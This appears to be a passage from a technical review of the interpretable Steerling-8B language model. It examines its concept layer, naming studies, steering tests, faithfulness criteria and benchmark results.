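Even a large contribution may have no effect on which word the model chooses. Suppose the main rival to "goal" is "match", with weights (1, 0.2) and a score of 3.4. "Football" adds 1.8 to both words. Without it, both scores would fall by 1.8, and "goal" would still be ahead by 0.6, which gives it a 65% chance if these are the only two candidates. "Football" is at the top of the list for "goal", but the lead over "match" comes entirely from the other three parts. To see why the model chose one word over another, a user would need the difference between each part's contributions to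 the two words.

### The share carried by named concepts

If the remainder determined most of the output, the list of concepts would be exact but useless. Training therefore drops the remainder at random, 30% of the time in the later stages, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily. Training also pushes the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out.

Madsen and colleagues measure the result as

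concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

where each term is the size of that part's contribution to a score. In the example, this is (2.05 + 1.2)/4, or 0.81. For Steerling-8B, it averaged 0.876, and 0.893 after further training to follow instructions.

This measure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't give the share that a user can read in words. It would still be 0.81 if the named concepts had added 0.05 and the unnamed ones 3.2. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because there are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and they are meant to represent what the named ones miss.

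People can name some of the model's unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports such concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. But these names need the same testing as the names researchers give to neurons in an ordinary network.

Guide Labs kept the remainder, although removing it would have made the concept contribution 1 by definition. In a smaller test model, removing it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%.

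### Whether the names fit

The name "football" should describe both when the concept becomes active and which words its direction makes more likely. The human study by Madsen and colleagues tested a prior question, whether the names suit the labeled text.

Nine people took part, and typically three of them judged each of the 100 concepts. They saw only words that were unusually common in chunks labeled with the concept. The researchers ranked the words by

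lift = word's frequency in chunks with the concept / word's frequency in all chunks

so a word that makes up 2% of the labeled text and 0.1% of all text has a lift of 20. In 55% of their responses, people said that the words formed a recognizable concept. They found 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from.

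| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.98 |
| Other participants | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighboring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that Mistral can name a group of related words at least as well as people can. However, the study covered about one concept in a thousand, and the participants never saw Steerling-8B's activations, so it can't show that the model's "football" concept becomes active for football.

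The evidence on activations is weaker than it looks. The average penalty for wrongly predicting which concepts a chunk contains was 0.002 per concept, but a model that ignored the text could get a penalty almost as low, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. The labeling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its own test. At that rate, giving every concept the same probability would produce a penalty of about 0.0023.

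The labels also don't say which token in a chunk expresses a concept. Training combines the activations k₁, k₂ and so on of all the masked tokens in the chunk:

probability that the chunk contains the concept = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

Activations of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. One high activation anywhere is enough to match the label, so "football" could become active on a comma.

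Mistral rated how well each concept's name fits the words that its direction raises most. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that some words fit and 4 that most do. Madsen and colleagues found that subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They changed their method of suppressing concepts so that this no longer happens, but the direction still lowers the scores of those words whenever the concept is active.

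Another risk is leakage, in which an activation carries information that its name doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues describe a "sports" activation that also holds information about gender. The sum would correctly predict the effect of changing this activation, despite the incomplete name. To discourage leakage, they replaced the model's activations with the labels early in training, as in an independently trained bottleneck. They phased this out because no labels are available in real use. Another penalty reduces the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but it detects only linear relationships between the two and can't detect extra information within a single named activation.

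### Steering the text with a concept

Guide Labs also tested steering, which pushes the model toward a concept by adding the concept's direction to the network's internal states in several layers before the concept layer. The researchers steered toward 72 randomly chosen concepts and had Mistral rate how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well it read, both from 0 to 2. The last column of the table is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

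| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After main training | None | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training | Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training | Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training | Steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was worse. Before the further training, steering also failed for many of the less frequent concepts. Roughly a third never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. A concept's direction can therefore be almost unconnected to the part of the model that detects it.

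The further training included short phases that taught the model to respond to steering. One penalty applied when a concept didn't become active after a push in its direction, and another when the output gave too little probability to words typical of the concept. The better scores afterwards show that this training worked, but not that the model uses "football" the same way when nobody is steering it.

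Steering may still be useful for controlling the model's output. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes adding, removing and combining concepts while the model writes, without changing the prompt. A better test of the explanations would be to remove the "football" contribution from ordinary output and check whether the text loses its football content. For comparison, the experimenter should also remove contributions of the same size from concepts with unrelated names.

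### Why a concept became active

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it predicts, within a stated margin, the effect of a change to the model or its input, and the change is of a kind covered in the model's training. For a model to count as inherently interpretable, they also require that the explained components are part of the calculation, that their names are accurate, and that together they account for a minimum share of the prediction. They say that meeting these requirements doesn't make the whole model understandable.

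The sum predicts exactly how a token's score will change if someone edits one concept and holds everything else fixed. It doesn't show how the network's 32 layers produced h, which determines the activations. Most of the concepts are topics, so they tend to describe what a text is about. Suppose a bank has the model write its loan decisions, and the model refuses an applicant because of her address. The largest contributions to the word "declined" might come from "credit risk" and "formal correspondence". Those numbers would be correct, but they wouldn't reveal that her address was the reason for the refusal.

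The model's second kind of explanation, which scores the input words, might show that the address mattered. It starts with the mask in place of a word, moves in small steps to the actual word and adds up the effects on the output score. The mask is a sensible starting point because the model learned in training to treat it as missing information. But each token in training was either masked or visible, so the model never saw the blends in between, although Madsen and colleagues say that the whole path is familiar to it.

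The third kind finds similar passages in the training text by searching an index of about 11 billion chunks for the closest matches. Madsen and colleagues state that this shows similarity and not influence, so a listed passage may not have affected the output. The index comes from a different, smaller model, and another trained network has to convert Steerling-8B's numbers before the search. The matches therefore only approximate what Steerling-8B represents as similar.

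### Performance and scale

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion chosen to improve weak points such as mathematics and code. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 10% behind in relative terms the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It beat Llama 2 7B, at 48.2%, but was far behind OLMo 2 7B, at 67.3%. The gap was wider for the versions trained to follow instructions. On six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five comparable models.

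These models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the penalty from adding the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the layer, using both diffusion and ordinary next-token prediction. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed with scale. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same length while the network grows. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter network, but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

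The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence covers a narrower range than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The computing budgets of the small models with a concept layer differed by a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of them, but there is no comparable model without the layer to test it against.

In the small models, all four of the paper's interpretability measures improved as computation increased. The table compares Steerling-8B's actual values with those extrapolated from this trend.

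| Measure | Predicted | Actual | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for wrong concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Fit between names and favored words (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The last two fell slightly short of the prediction. The overlap was lower than expected before instruction training, which nearly doubled it, and Madsen and colleagues can only guess at the cause. The measures therefore support the claim that a concept layer still works in a larger model. They are weaker evidence that larger models are easier to understand, because none of them tests whether a person understands the model better.

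### Outside assessments and another approach

Guide Labs made all of these measurements and has a commercial interest in them. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes an invitation-only product based on the model. There seems to be no independent test of the explanations yet.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The objection is too strong for the concept layer, where removing a concept's contribution changes a word's score. But it may well be right about decisions that the network makes in earlier layers and the concepts merely pass on.

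*Predictive Concept Decoders* (December 2025) instead trains a second model to put an existing model's internal states into words. Developers can use this method on a model they already have, whereas Guide Labs had to train a new one, which took about 21 days on 320 processors. But the second model's words play no part in the first model's calculation, so deleting them can't change the answer. Their faithfulness depends entirely on how well the second model has learned to read the first. In Steerling-8B, by contrast, the activations and directions help determine the next word, and the main doubt is whether their names describe them accurately.
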